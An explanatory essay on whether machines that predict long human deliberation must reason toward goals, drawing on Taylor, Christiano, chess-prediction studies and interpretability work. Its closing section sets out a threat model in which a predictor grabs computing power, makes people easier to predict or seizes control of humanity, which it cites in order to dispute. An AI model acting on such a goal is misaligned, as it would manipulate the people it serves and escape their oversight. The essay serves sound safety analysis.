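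The mathematician Timothy Gowers raised a version of this problem in 2009. Large online collaborations usually gave each participant a small separate task, and he wondered about problems that don't naturally split into a vast number of subtasks. Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* describes how participants in his experiment, Polymath, solved a puzzle related to tic-tac-toe through comments on a blog. Short written contributions can therefore solve a hard problem even if nobody knows beforehand how to divide it. But unlike the relay players and the copies in HCH, the people who wrote the comments could follow the discussion from day to day, think about it in between and remember what they had thought.

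The authority could measure this loss without AI. It could give one question to several toxicologists who each work alone for two weeks, and the same question to several relays of 80 toxicologists who each work for an hour and pass on a notebook. If the relays answered "yes" and "no" about as often as the individuals did, notes would probably be an adequate substitute for memory on similar questions. If they didn't, even a machine that perfectly predicted every hour of the relay would give the wrong odds for the researcher's verdict.

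## Does predicting a long deliberation require goal-directed reasoning?

A machine that writes the researcher's notebook hour by hour follows the decisions she would make. If she would rerun an analysis, the machine writes that down and continues from there. A machine that predicts her verdict directly has to work it out without her decisions to guide it. According to the argument that Taylor described in 2016, it can do so accurately only if it uses goal-directed reasoning itself.

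### The argument in five premises

Taylor developed the argument over several comments, mostly in answer to a commenter who doubted it. Written out, it has five premises:

1. The researcher's verdict depends on which thoughts she pursues during the two weeks.
2. Simulating her exactly would take far more computation than anyone could afford.
3. A cheaper predictor cannot run every calculation that might help, so it must choose which ones to run.
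4. To predict well, it must choose calculations by how useful it expects them to be.
5. Choosing by expected usefulness is goal-directed reasoning.

If all five claims are true, any feasible machine that accurately predicts her over two weeks has at least one goal, which is to make an accurate prediction. This goal is internal because it concerns only the machine's own computation.

Taylor started from a simple model of how people think. A person quickly recognises what kind of question they face and tries an approach that suits it. They respond to the result in the same way, and repeat this until they reach an answer. Taylor expected the brain's real procedure to be much more complicated but to have something in common with this model.

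Taylor's example was a hard mathematics question. A person answers it by breaking it into parts, and a machine that predicts the person's (presumably correct) answer might have to do the same. If the machine picks unhelpful parts, most of its work will be irrelevant to the person's answer, and only a huge amount of hardware could make up for that. Taylor concluded that the machine would have to be at least as good at planning its calculations as the person is at planning an answer, although its intermediate steps might look quite different.

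Suppose the water authority's machine gives "no" a 50% chance. It could check whether the second study used clean samples, which would move its estimate to 95% or 5%. Or it could work out how the researcher would react to a review article, which would move the estimate only to 55% or 45%. If the machine is well calibrated and gives "no" a probability of p, its expected squared error is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 now, 0.0475 after the check on the samples, and 0.2475 after the review article. The check reduces the expected error by 81 times as much as the review article does, so it is the better use of computation unless it takes more than 81 times as much.

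### One minute and two weeks

Taylor was less sure that the argument holds for a minute of thought, because quick pattern recognition might be enough to predict the result. If the researcher chooses between two lines of thought every minute, she could have taken any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths after ten minutes, and a machine that had seen many thousands of similar stretches could learn where most of those paths lead. After 4,800 minutes there are about 10¹⁴⁴⁵ paths. Many of them end in the same place, but no collection of examples could cover them all.

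The need for planning begins somewhere between a minute and two weeks, but nobody knows where. Christiano recalled a suggestion, which he thought came from Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, that developers can directly train a network to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. Taylor doubted that simple planning would be enough beyond about an hour for a person doing new research. The estimates for GPT-6 Astra answering without written reasoning start at 8 minutes, which is 4,800 times as long as a tenth of a second. So the limit on what a network can do in one pass has risen a lot, though those estimates don't show whether Astra plans its calculations within the pass.

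### Soares's version

Taylor paraphrased a different argument, made by Soares. If a machine can predict a person who makes plans, there must be some explanation of how it does so. It might be running a learned physical model of her, but that would take too much computation for any real machine. Or it might infer her goal and then use its own planning ability to work out how someone with that goal would proceed.

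The machine plans its own calculations in Taylor's version, whereas in Soares's it plans the toxicology. There it infers that the researcher wants the authority to make a safe choice, works out how best to establish whether the chemical is safe, and predicts that she will do that. Rice quotes a claim with a similar example, in which the machine models the human as "an approximately rational consequentialist agent".

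This method assumes that she plans as well as the machine does. The machine might find that the best plan is to check the sample records on the first day, and predict that she will, when she would not get to them until the eighth. Getting the day wrong is harmless if only the verdict matters, but predicting that she checks the records when she never would is a serious error. Hu and colleagues suspected that written reasoning causes a similar problem in predictions of survey answers.

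There is also some evidence that inferring people's goals helps, since HUMANLM predicted replies better when it first generated a description of the person's state of mind. But goals were only one of six things in that description, so they may have contributed little.

In a comment on Arbital, Christiano describes a more extreme possibility raised by Yudkowsky. A machine might learn the rule that a person approves of whatever maximises expected utility, but get her values slightly wrong and predict that she would approve of an action that kills her. Christiano objects that any human would find this prediction comically bad. He accepts that the mistake might seem so obvious only because we are humans predicting humans, but thinks a machine could easily learn that people don't generally endorse actions that kill them.

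Soares's argument also depends on the machine's success having no other good explanation. The commenter suggested that a neural network could learn an approximate model of how a person thinks, without simulating her brain and without any built-in ability to plan. The commenter's own behaviour seemed mostly predictable from a model much simpler than a whole brain. On this view, a machine doesn't need special planning faculties to predict planners, just as it doesn't need special weather faculties to predict the weather. Taylor was not sure what to think of Soares's argument. She answered this objection with her own version, but later returned to predictors that infer a person's goal and plan toward it.

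### When her choices don't matter

The researcher's choices may not affect her verdict. If every reasonable route leads to "no", the machine doesn't need to predict which one she takes. But it still has to find out that the evidence supports "no". If that takes an expert eight days, the machine has to do its own research and decide what to look at. Convergence therefore removes the need for planning only when the answer is easy to see or the machine already has the crucial fact, such as that the samples were contaminated.

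The authority might also accept a less accurate prediction. The statistician who counted sixteen rejections in twenty cases can predict rejection every time without making any choices about what to compute, and would be right about 80% of the time if the pattern continued. Taylor's argument applies only to accuracy beyond what simple rules like this can reach, and nobody has measured how much that is for two-week verdicts.

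No one in the discussion disputed that an exact simulation would take an impractical amount of computation. Storing an answer to every possible question would be equally impractical. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ possible strings of 20 words, more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

### What weather forecasting shows

Taylor accepted that very good weather forecasting would also need some simple planning, such as deciding to simulate the clouds over an important region. She suggested that a neural network could choose which simulations to run, and that training could reinforce each choice according to how much it improved the forecast.

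The commenter replied that this was a different argument. Taylor had claimed in her post that a machine needs planning to predict planners because it has to imitate them. She was now claiming that any hard prediction requires the machine to set priorities. Weather involves no planning, so a weather forecaster's need to set priorities can't come from imitating a planner.

Good forecasts need even less planning than Taylor supposed. Some hurricane models place a fine grid over the storm and move it as the storm moves, following a rule that programmers wrote in advance. GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind published in 2023, forecasts up to ten days ahead in six-hour steps. At each step it applies the same sequence of calculations to the whole globe, without choosing what to simulate. It beat the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures.

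So a prediction can be difficult without requiring the machine to choose its calculations. But GraphCast learned from 39 years of records of one atmosphere that always follows the same physical laws, while the researcher's two weeks would include findings that are in no training data. Taylor expected simple planning to work fairly well for predicting the weather but not for predicting a person doing new research, and GraphCast's success is consistent with that.

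Weather forecasting is also only weak evidence that this kind of planning is harmless. A commenter on *how would a language model become goal directed* repeats the view that goal-directed reasoning is dangerous in broad domains, where a system could use anything in the world as a means to its goal, and not in narrow ones such as chess. When a machine predicts the researcher, it might choose only among calculations, a narrow set of options. But to select the calculations that matter, it would need information about laboratories, regulators and the researcher herself, so it would have to model far more of the world than a weather system does.

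### Can habit replace choice?

A predictor might run useful calculations without comparing them with alternatives. People tie their shoelaces without weighing different methods, and a machine could have learned equally fixed habits about what to compute.

Psychologists have studied this difference in animals. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, quotes Dickinson (2016), who holds that two separable processes, one goal-directed and one habitual, control actions that animals learn for a reward. A standard way to tell them apart is to make the reward unattractive. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for sweet pellets, and later make it ill after it eats the same pellets elsewhere. If it then presses less, even before pressing has brought another pellet, it was pressing to get the pellets. Rats trained for much longer often keep pressing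 as before.

The authority could run a similar test on its machine. A predictor trained on 100 toxicologists might always spend most of its computation on sample quality, because that usually decided their verdicts. The testers would then tell it that, in this case, the researcher will never see the sample records. The machine would stop working on the samples at once if it chose its calculations by expected usefulness, but if it acted from habit it would continue, at least until further training changed the habit.

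A habit can replace much deliberation. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, searched through possible continuations before each move, and its neural network learned to suggest the moves that the search had favoured. Without search, the network had an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 3,055. This was close to the 3,144 of an earlier program that used search and beat the European champion in 2015. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, so deliberation still added more than 2,000 points, even in a game with fixed rules and unlimited practice. Habits learned from old cases would probably help less with the researcher's question, which may have no close precedent.

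The machine must make some of its choices by habit. Deciding which calculation to run is itself a calculation, and if the machine first had to decide whether that calculation was worth running, and so on, it would never begin. In Taylor's account, human thought also relies on quick recognition. Her argument therefore can't require a good predictor to deliberate about everything it does.

A series of habitual steps can also amount to deliberation. A language model that writes out its thoughts produces each token in one pass, and nobody has designed it to compare alternatives within that pass. But over a few dozen tokens, it can write that the sample records would settle the question sooner than the review article. If writing this leads the model to look at the records first, it has chosen based on expected usefulness, even though each step may be habitual.

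A predictor could probably rely on habit for questions like those in its training data. To predict the outcome of two weeks of new research, it would need either an implausible number of habits or a way to combine a smaller number to suit the case. If it combined them according to what each would contribute, it would be doing what Taylor called planning.

### What kind of goal-directed reasoning?

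Arbital's definition of consequentialist reasoning includes choosing calculations by their expected results. The post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* uses a stricter definition, under which a consequentialist acts like an expected utility maximiser and considers every route to its objective, including manipulating people or hacking its own hardware.

The post starts from much the same observation as Taylor's argument, that a predictor makes thousands of decisions a second about which inputs to attend to, which calculations to prioritise and when to stop. The post's author concludes that a system trained to make those decisions well would naturally use any new ability for the same purpose, but admits that this doesn't necessarily follow.

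One reader objected that developers normally make predictors by fitting a model to past observations, so they have no reason to expect a planner of this kind. Training changes a model in small steps, and a half-developed planner would sometimes make a less accurate prediction to influence events. Training would then weaken whatever had caused that prediction. This is a good objection to the claim that predictors will try to control the world. But Taylor's claim is more modest, and fitting past observations can reward a system for choosing its calculations well.

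A system can also be able to pursue goals without having one permanent goal. In *context dependent consequentialism*, Gillen and mattmacdermott debate whether a highly capable system would have long-term goals that stay the same across contexts. Gillen thinks it would. He points out that someone who drops everything whenever they see ice cream is worse at whatever else they do, and will try to correct this if they can. mattmacdermott thinks parts of the argument seem shaky. Taylor's premises don't require a permanent goal. A machine could aim to predict the researcher accurately today and rainfall accurately tomorrow.

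### Whose goals steer a simulation?

A step-by-step simulation of the researcher's work has to include goal-directed reasoning, because she reasons toward goals. For example, a model simulating her notebook might write that she will rerun the statistics to settle a disagreement between two studies. That entry records a choice made for its expected result. An emulation of her brain would make the same choice in simulated neurons.

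Her goals direct the work in the notebook, and the machine follows even her bad decisions. When the machine predicts directly, its own goal of accuracy determines what it computes next, so it might never rerun the statistics if something else shows what she will write.

People can also read the notebook. Another toxicologist could see why the predicted researcher dropped her first opinion, and object if the reason made no sense. In a direct prediction, the corresponding choices are patterns of activity inside a network, which are much harder to interpret. Taylor worried about a predictor that planned competently in a way nobody could easily understand. She saw an advantage in supervising a system's intermediate steps during training, so that its planning looked more like the kind people understand.

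A written simulation may still involve choices that nobody can see. A model writing the notebook has to decide whether to cover a day of reading in one line or ten pages, and it may choose based on what most affects the verdict. The written reasons are also informative only if they produce the verdict. A readable notebook can therefore show the researcher's goals without showing everything that determined the prediction.

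### Must the builders understand it first?

Taylor's post also concluded that if the predictor uses goal-directed reasoning, its builders probably need to understand such reasoning before they can build it. That would have been a strong reason to work on the theory of rational choice, as MIRI did.

The commenter had already discussed this with Soares and still saw no reason to believe it. People expect to build machines that predict many kinds of systems without first understanding each kind, and the commenter asked why planners should be different. Computer vision seemed similar, since networks learn to recognise objects even though nobody can write down how.

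Taylor relayed three reasons why Soares considered vision an easier case. Recognising an object doesn't take a long chain of dependent steps, so a network with a fixed number of layers can do it. People also recognise objects with something similar to a neural network. Finally, planning toward the wrong goal is much more dangerous than misidentifying an object. The commenter answered that people also plan with neural networks, so the comparison suggests that machines can learn to plan.

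Their main example of a machine that might do so was the neural Turing machine, a 2014 design in which a network learns to read from and write to a separate memory. Taylor agreed that such a system could probably learn to plan without anyone understanding how it did so. She then narrowed her claim to safety, arguing that builders might need to understand planning to train safe predictors of people who plan, since a predictor that was only partly accurate could plan toward the wrong goal.

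Christiano mostly accepted that predictors need goal-directed machinery. He didn't expect developers to directly train a simple model to solve every problem a person can solve, but he thought they could train one to control other computational machinery. That model's behaviour would be goal-directed because training had optimised it to achieve a result.

Using "just" a predictor of intelligent people to solve a hard problem may therefore not make the problem any easier. Rice quotes a similar complaint, that saying the AI will model humans may sweep "the same unsolved issues under the rug". Leaving goal-directed reasoning out of the design doesn't help either. As Christiano put the argument, the reasoning will probably appear anyway, and nobody will understand how it works because a brute-force search produced it.

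Christiano disagreed with MIRI about what researchers should do next. One of his reasons concerned decision theories, which are accounts of how to choose given one's beliefs and desires. An agent can use any of several such theories and never see a reason to switch. Yudkowsky therefore wanted designers to give the machine the right theory at the start, or at least a sound way of handling their uncertainty about which one is right. Christiano wanted the machine to defer to people, who could correct it later.

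A critic could answer that a wrong theory might cause a disaster before anyone corrected it. Philosophers have found unexpected problems such as Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs every other consideration. Christiano saw some merit in this objection, but he regarded the risk as a separate and much less urgent problem because people could make the same mistakes without AI.

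Christiano also thought Yudkowsky had not properly considered reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results, as a way to teach machines how to think. Yudkowsky often said that safety research on deep learning would not apply to extremely powerful AI. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky consistently avoided the most plausible case in which deep learning would be a central part of such a system.

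Finally, Christiano wanted researchers to start with the alignment problems of existing techniques, because these problems are concrete and work on them will matter most if powerful AI arrives soon. If new techniques brought new difficulties, researchers could deal with those afterwards. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky expected the new difficulties to be the biggest and wanted to work on them first.

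But Christiano also mentioned that if people lack a good theory of decision-making, the algorithms they understand will tend to lose out to algorithms they don't, which could make alignment much harder.

### A predictor with a faulty decision theory

Taylor also described a situation in which builders might need some theory. Suppose a person is writing a paper on decision theory, and the machine predicts her by inferring her goal and planning toward it. The machine needs a decision theory of its own to make the plan. If it can't learn the right one, it may predict her badly. Taylor presented this as the best case she could make for the argument, but said she was not completely convinced.

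According to the discussion, if one model predicts badly because its decision theory is faulty, a closely related model with a better theory probably predicts better. Once some examples distinguish the two, the system can switch to the better one.

A guarantee that a system will use a better model if it has one helps only when the system has such a model. If models can differ in 20 yes-or-no features, covering every combination takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 models, whereas a system that could correct one feature at a time would have only 20 corrections to consider. One participant therefore preferred a guarantee that the system would correct any predictable bias. The same participant conceded that if the features separate so neatly, a system can probably learn from all million models efficiently.

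This difficulty isn't specific to decision theory, since a machine with mistaken beliefs about toxicology would have it too. The participants in the exchange eventually agreed that using the wrong decision theory is a mild kind of failure. A system that couldn't cope with it would be unable to withstand a malicious predictor. The case shows that subtle errors can stay hidden most of the time, but it is a weak argument for working out the philosophy first.

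### What reasoning models add

Developers have since done roughly what Christiano described. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it had trained similar models. For one of them, R1-Zero, it took a model trained to predict text and rewarded it only for correct answers in the required format. The model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from about 16% to over 70%. During training it began to write longer chains of thought, go back over earlier steps and try different approaches, although DeepSeek had not given it worked examples of how to do this.

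Learned reasoning can also resemble human reasoning in its biases and shortcuts. The article *meta learned models of cognition* reviews models that learn how to approach a new problem by training on many related ones. Some reproduced human biases about probability, and others learned rules of thumb that people use to make decisions.

These results are strong evidence that developers don't need to understand goal-directed reasoning to build a machine that does it. In 2016 Taylor cited work on attention, which lets a network pick out the inputs that matter, as a sign that people's limited understanding of planning was already limiting their progress. The transformer, which relies heavily on attention, appeared the following year and drew little on decision theory. Her narrower claim about safety is still open, because she was worried about machines that plan in ways their developers don't understand.

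It is less clear whether predicting people also leads a machine to develop such reasoning. R1-Zero was rewarded for solving problems, where trying different approaches and checking the results obviously helps. Gandhi and colleagues came closer to the researcher's case by rewarding thoughts that made a person's actual words more probable. This resembles Taylor's scheme for choosing weather simulations, and the thoughts did improve the predictions.

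But a person produces a line of conversation in seconds, and Taylor thought planning would become necessary only for much longer tasks. The model may also have learned a habit of writing thoughts that usually help, without comparing them with alternatives. Someone could test this by giving it conversations in which its usual thoughts are useless and seeing whether it writes different ones without further training.

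## What do experiments show about planning inside predictors of people?

Board games offer a clean, small-scale test of Taylor's argument, because people plan when they play and websites record every move. The chess site Lichess also records the players' ratings, which average about 1500, and the time left on their clocks. A player usually has 20 or more legal moves, so a program guessing at random would rarely pick the one she played.

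The simplest predictor is a network trained only to imitate the moves people chose in millions of recorded games. It takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability in a single pass, without trying out moves to see what follows. A program with search uses the same kind of network but also tries a move, then a likely reply, then an answer to that, and judges the resulting position. After many such trials, it raises the probability of moves that led to good positions. If predicting planners takes planning, as Taylor and Soares argued, search should improve the predictions, especially for players who plan a lot.

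Most of these programs use Monte Carlo tree search. On each trial, the search follows the move with the highest value of Q + cP√N/(1 + n). Q is the average result of trying the move, and P is the probability that a person would play it, according to the imitation network. N is the number of trials from the current position, and n is the number of those that tried the move. A larger constant c keeps the search closer to the moves people would probably play.

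Suppose a natural move has P = 60% and Q = 0.1, and a strange move has P = 5% and Q = 0.4. The search has tried the natural move 12 times and the strange one four times. With c = 1, their scores are 0.28 and 0.44, so the search tries the strange move next. With c = 5, the scores are 1.02 and 0.60, so it tries the natural move next.

### Does search improve predictions of human moves?

Planning at first seemed to make predictors of people less accurate. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained nine networks called Maia, each on 12 million chess games between players in one band of ratings. Adding ten trials of search lowered the networks' accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, predicted at most 41% of human moves. Limiting how far ahead it searched made it play worse but didn't make it better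 at predicting weak players. A program that plans its own moves well can therefore be poor at predicting people who plan less well, which is a problem for Soares's version of the argument.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added search to the same Maia networks, with 50 trials per move, and varied c. For players rated 1900, accuracy rose by about a point when c was 2, but fell below its level without search when c was 0.5. So the earlier search had probably strayed too far from human play. Predicting players rated 1100 required a higher c, and search hardly improved accuracy for them. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply, so there is more to gain from modelling their plans.

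*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, a network trained on 91 million games of blitz, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for all their moves. Allie predicted both a player's next move and how long the player would think about it, and searched more when the predicted time was longer. Search raised its overall accuracy in predicting moves by only 0.2 percentage points, and the improvement appeared among players rated 2300 and above.

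That small gain came with a large improvement in how well Allie played. Against opponents rated about 2500, it performed at a level of 2136 without search and 2528 with it. A player can make 40 sound moves and still lose by leaving a piece undefended on the next one. Similarly, a predictor could get nearly every minute of the toxicologist's fortnight right but miss the one in which she decides to ask for the raw data.

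Allie also predicted who would win directly, in one pass of its network, without playing out the rest of the game. Its estimates matched the real results about as well as Stockfish's did after searching a million positions, although Allie knew the players' ratings and Stockfish didn't. This problem is much easier than the toxicologist's, because a game has only three possible results, and the ratings and the pieces on the board are already good evidence of which to expect.

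In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested Maia-3, a newer imitation network, on the same 884,049 positions as Allie. Maia-3 was more accurate without search than Allie was with it, and has less than a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns).

In *Matilda*, a single-author preprint, Carlson (2026) added search to a smaller version of Maia-3. Maia-3 proposes 16 moves, Stockfish evaluates them, and a small extra network learns how much to adjust their probabilities. In blitz games by players rated 3000 or more, accuracy rose by six points.

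| Study | Players | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg | Chess, 1100–1900 | up to 52.9% | 5–10 points lower |
| Jacob and colleagues (best c) | Chess, 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| | Chess, 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| | Chess, 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| | Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Blitz chess, all levels | 55.7% | 55.9% |
| Monroe and colleagues | Same positions | 57.1% | – |
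| Carlson | Blitz chess, 3000+ | 60.1% | 66.1% |

Carlson's six points include the effects of extra training as well as search. To separate the two, he trained smaller versions on identical data, with and without Stockfish's evaluations. He measured error as the average negative logarithm of the probability each version gave to the move actually played. Adding the evaluations reduced this error by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. The version without evaluations was only about 0.5% better than Maia-3, so search seems to account for most of the improvement.

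The biggest reduction, 41%, came in positions where Maia-3's top-ranked move was a tactical mistake and the player chose Stockfish's top move instead. When players avoided the mistake but played a different move from Stockfish's, Stockfish's evaluations made the predictions slightly worse. Search therefore helps predict experts mainly when they find the best move.

There are two reasons to be careful with the results for the very best players. Maia-3 was trained on relatively few games above 2600, so search may be making up for missing data as well as modelling plans. Cheating is common at this level. Between 76% and 98% of the raw data from players rated above 3000 came from accounts that Lichess had labelled as programs or flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed these accounts, but any undetected cheats would be copying a search program, which would make search look more useful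 at predicting people than it is.

His results in Go suggest that the benefit doesn't come only from cheats or from experts memorising a computer's moves, though the gains are small. Search reduced the error by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before players could study with superhuman programs, and by 2.2% for games from 2025. It made almost no difference for strong amateurs.

It is less clear whether search helps more when people think for longer. Jacob and colleagues report that accuracy improves further in games with longer time limits. Carlson's full system reduced the error for players above 3000 by 32% in rapid games and by 18% in blitz, which is faster. But Maia-3 had trained only on blitz, so Carlson's system had more error to correct in rapid games. Across all the games, the system helped slightly more when players had under ten seconds left than when they had over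 a minute, which is the opposite of what we would expect if longer thought made search more useful.

Most online games are fast, and Zhang and colleagues leave slower ones to future work. Most of the people in these data therefore had little time to reason, as in SimBench, where having the model reason before answering made hardly any difference. The experiments support the idea that modelling plans helps to predict people who plan well, but they can't show how much it would help to predict two weeks of reflection.

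### Can a network look ahead without search?

A network without search might still plan within its single pass, so the comparisons above don't show which predictors plan. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

The best-studied example is the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself. As Monroe and colleagues explain, Leela trains this network to predict which moves its search will choose. The search typically evaluates hundreds of positions before each move, and the network predicts the result in one pass. The network is therefore a direct predictor of a planner, although the planner is a program, not a person.

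Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network with activation patching. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, and this one keeps a separate set for each of the 64 squares. The team took a chess puzzle and made a small change, such as removing a piece, that affected which move was best. They ran the network on both versions, then copied the activations for one square from the altered puzzle into a run on the original. If the answer changed, the network had been using information stored at that square.

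In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black captures it, and White wins by moving a rook to h4, where nothing happens until that second move. Across the puzzles, patching the square of the player's second move could cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. That square should hardly matter if the network judged the first move only by its immediate appearance. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, patching the most influential other square would on average have cut the probability only to about 37%.

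The team also found a connection that carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first one. This connection is one of roughly 1.5 million numbers that control where the network's attention goes. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had about the same effect as reducing the probability of the right move from 50% to 18% or less. A simple program also predicted the player's second move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. That result alone shows only that the activations contained the information, but the interventions show that the network used it.

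Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely. They started with 900,000 and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a weaker network didn't. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move. The researchers don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

Later work, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), reports that the network can look further, processing information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considering several lines of play, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead. A network's answer may therefore reflect those preferences even when it has computed a good plan.

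Finding look-ahead in a network that had learned only from human games would be more informative. Monroe and colleagues found patterns of activity in Maia-3 that corresponded to tactics such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others. They leave how the network supports planning to later work. Maia-3 represents each square separately, so someone could repeat Jenner and colleagues' interventions on it. If patching the squares of later moves changed Maia-3's predictions more for a player rated 2500 than for one rated 1100, that would be good evidence that it models how far ahead people plan.

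### Do language models prepare for later words?

In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The first line of one couplet ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features that represent "rabbit" were already active, and the line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending with "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended naturally with "green" but no longer rhymed. The intervention also changed the earlier words in the line, so the model must have been using the last word to choose them. The researchers had expected it to improvise until it reached the end of the line.

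Representing "rabbit" early is a forecast of what the poet will write when a model is predicting a poet, and it works as a plan when the same model writes its own poem. The study doesn't show that learning to predict text was enough to produce this ability, because Anthropic had also trained the model in other ways.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, had already asked whether models compute things at one token to help predict later ones. They compared two explanations for signs of planning. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something it doesn't need yet because a later prediction will use it. Under "breadcrumbs", whatever helps to predict the next token also happens to help with later ones. The toxicologist would be pre-caching if she copied down a batch number on the third day only for use on the ninth. If she wrote it down for the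 third day's analysis and later found it useful again, it would be a breadcrumb.

To tell these apart, the researchers changed how some models learn. Normally, an error on a later token can adjust the calculations at earlier ones. They blocked this, so that training adjusted the calculations at each token only to improve the prediction at that token. If models usually prepare for later tokens, this change should make them noticeably worse. The results suggested that small models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) prepare little on ordinary text. Preparation mattered more as models got larger, and its effect was no longer negligible in the larger ones. On an artificial task that required preparation, models learned to do it.

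*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), a follow-up on Google's Gemma 2 model, supports the breadcrumbs explanation. It describes a simple program trained to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the model's activations. The features that looked most like the product of pre-caching were less useful for these predictions than features that directly helped predict the next token. The study concludes that this apparent look-ahead does not come from planning. This needn't conflict with the rhyming results, because the Gemma test measured how well features generally predict the next few tokens, whereas choosing a word in advance is unusually useful for writing a couplet.

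How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's calculations contain about each token of its answer before it begins to answer. When models produced text from an artificial grammar, the information was mostly about the next few tokens. When they had to find a path, the calculations also contained a lot of information about later steps. Working out later steps first is more useful in this task because a wrong first turn can ruin a route. Unlike the rhyme study, this measurement doesn't show that the model used the information.

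### Internal and external goals

Leela's network looks ahead to plan chess moves. Taylor's argument is about a predictor that plans its own calculations, choosing them by how useful it expects them to be. A small experiment by Carlson comes closest to testing this.

He asked whether a program could estimate, before searching a position, how much search would improve its prediction of the player's move. For each position, the program could skip the search, run a shallow one or run a deep one. It chose the option with the highest g − λk, where g is the expected improvement, k is the amount of computation and λ is the weight given to computation. With half the computation needed for a shallow search of every position, it got 82% of the benefit. Spreading the same amount of search without regard to expected benefit got 51%.

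This is about the simplest possible form of internal goal. It supports Taylor's claim that choosing calculations this way helps a predictor with limited computing power. It doesn't show that all predictors must choose, since a program with enough computing power could search everywhere. The benefit also depends on the basis for choosing. Allie searched more where it predicted that people would think longer, which made it play better, but it predicted moves no better than a version that searched the same amount in every position.

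Carlson designed his program to make these choices, however, and the evidence that networks learn to make them on their own is weaker. The interventions on Leela and Claude show that the networks represent later moves or words and use those representations, but not that either network compares the value of two calculations and picks the better one. Leela's network looks ahead more in some positions than in others. This could be such a choice, but training might simply have made the network look ahead whenever a position has certain features, and pre-caching could be automatic in the same way.

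None of these experiments gives evidence of an external goal. Predicting a player's moves may require a network to represent her goal of winning, but the network doesn't have to have the same goal. Maia predicts bad mistakes more accurately than Leela does, and a network that favoured winning moves whatever the player was likely to do would predict those mistakes poorly. It is harder to tell from its outputs whether Leela's network has an external goal, because the move its search would choose is usually also the best way to win.

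Allie can use the same search for winning moves to predict games or to play them. For a recorded game, the search only helps Allie predict what the player did. Once Zhang and colleagues connected Allie to Lichess, the search chose moves that beat real opponents. It then served a goal beyond prediction because people used Allie's output to play, and tests of Allie's predictions would not have revealed the difference.

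Those tests couldn't have detected an external goal, because the games were over before the networks saw them and no prediction could change what a player did. Researchers could test for one by showing players some of a network's predictions before they move, training the network on the results, and checking whether it shifts towards predictions that make people easier to predict.

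## Is a predictor that reasons toward goals dangerous?

If Taylor is right, the water authority's machine needs at least an internal goal, because it has to choose the calculations that will most improve its prediction. This goal is harmless if it only leads the machine to check the sample records before the review article. But a capable enough system might find better ways to be accurate, such as taking over more computers or making the researcher easier to predict.

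Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that even an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions, "needs goals in order to decide how to think". He was replying to people who wanted to build an oracle and thought it would need no goals. An oracle has to choose what to learn, what information to keep and which of all possible answers to give. He thought people overlook this because answering a question doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. Someone who tells a stranger the time isn't aware of wanting anything, but she relies on a watch she chose to buy and on having learned as a baby to turn her head. As an example of how a badly designed oracle could go wrong, Yudkowsky described one that fills the universe with tiny users asking easy questions.

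Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, wrote this out as an argument in five steps so that they could attack it:

1. A machine that imitates a person has to predict what she would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and what to think.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is to predict accurately.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is to gain complete control over humanity first, if possible, and then use every available resource.
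5. The part of the machine that makes the decisions will recognise this and do it.

The first three steps are close to Taylor's argument. Someone can accept them and still reject the last two, as Cohen and Hutter do.

### Would an imitator try to take control?

Cohen and Hutter observe that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who had it would let everyone die. A machine that did both would be imitating people very badly, even though training pushes it to imitate them well. They therefore expect anyone who predicts this outcome to defend every step of the argument carefully.

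*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022) proves something similar for a machine that can ask the person what she would do. If an event would have been unlikely with her acting the whole time, the theorem puts an upper limit on its probability when the machine acts instead. The machine needs to ask her less and less often, but nobody can consult a person who is 600 years into a reflection.

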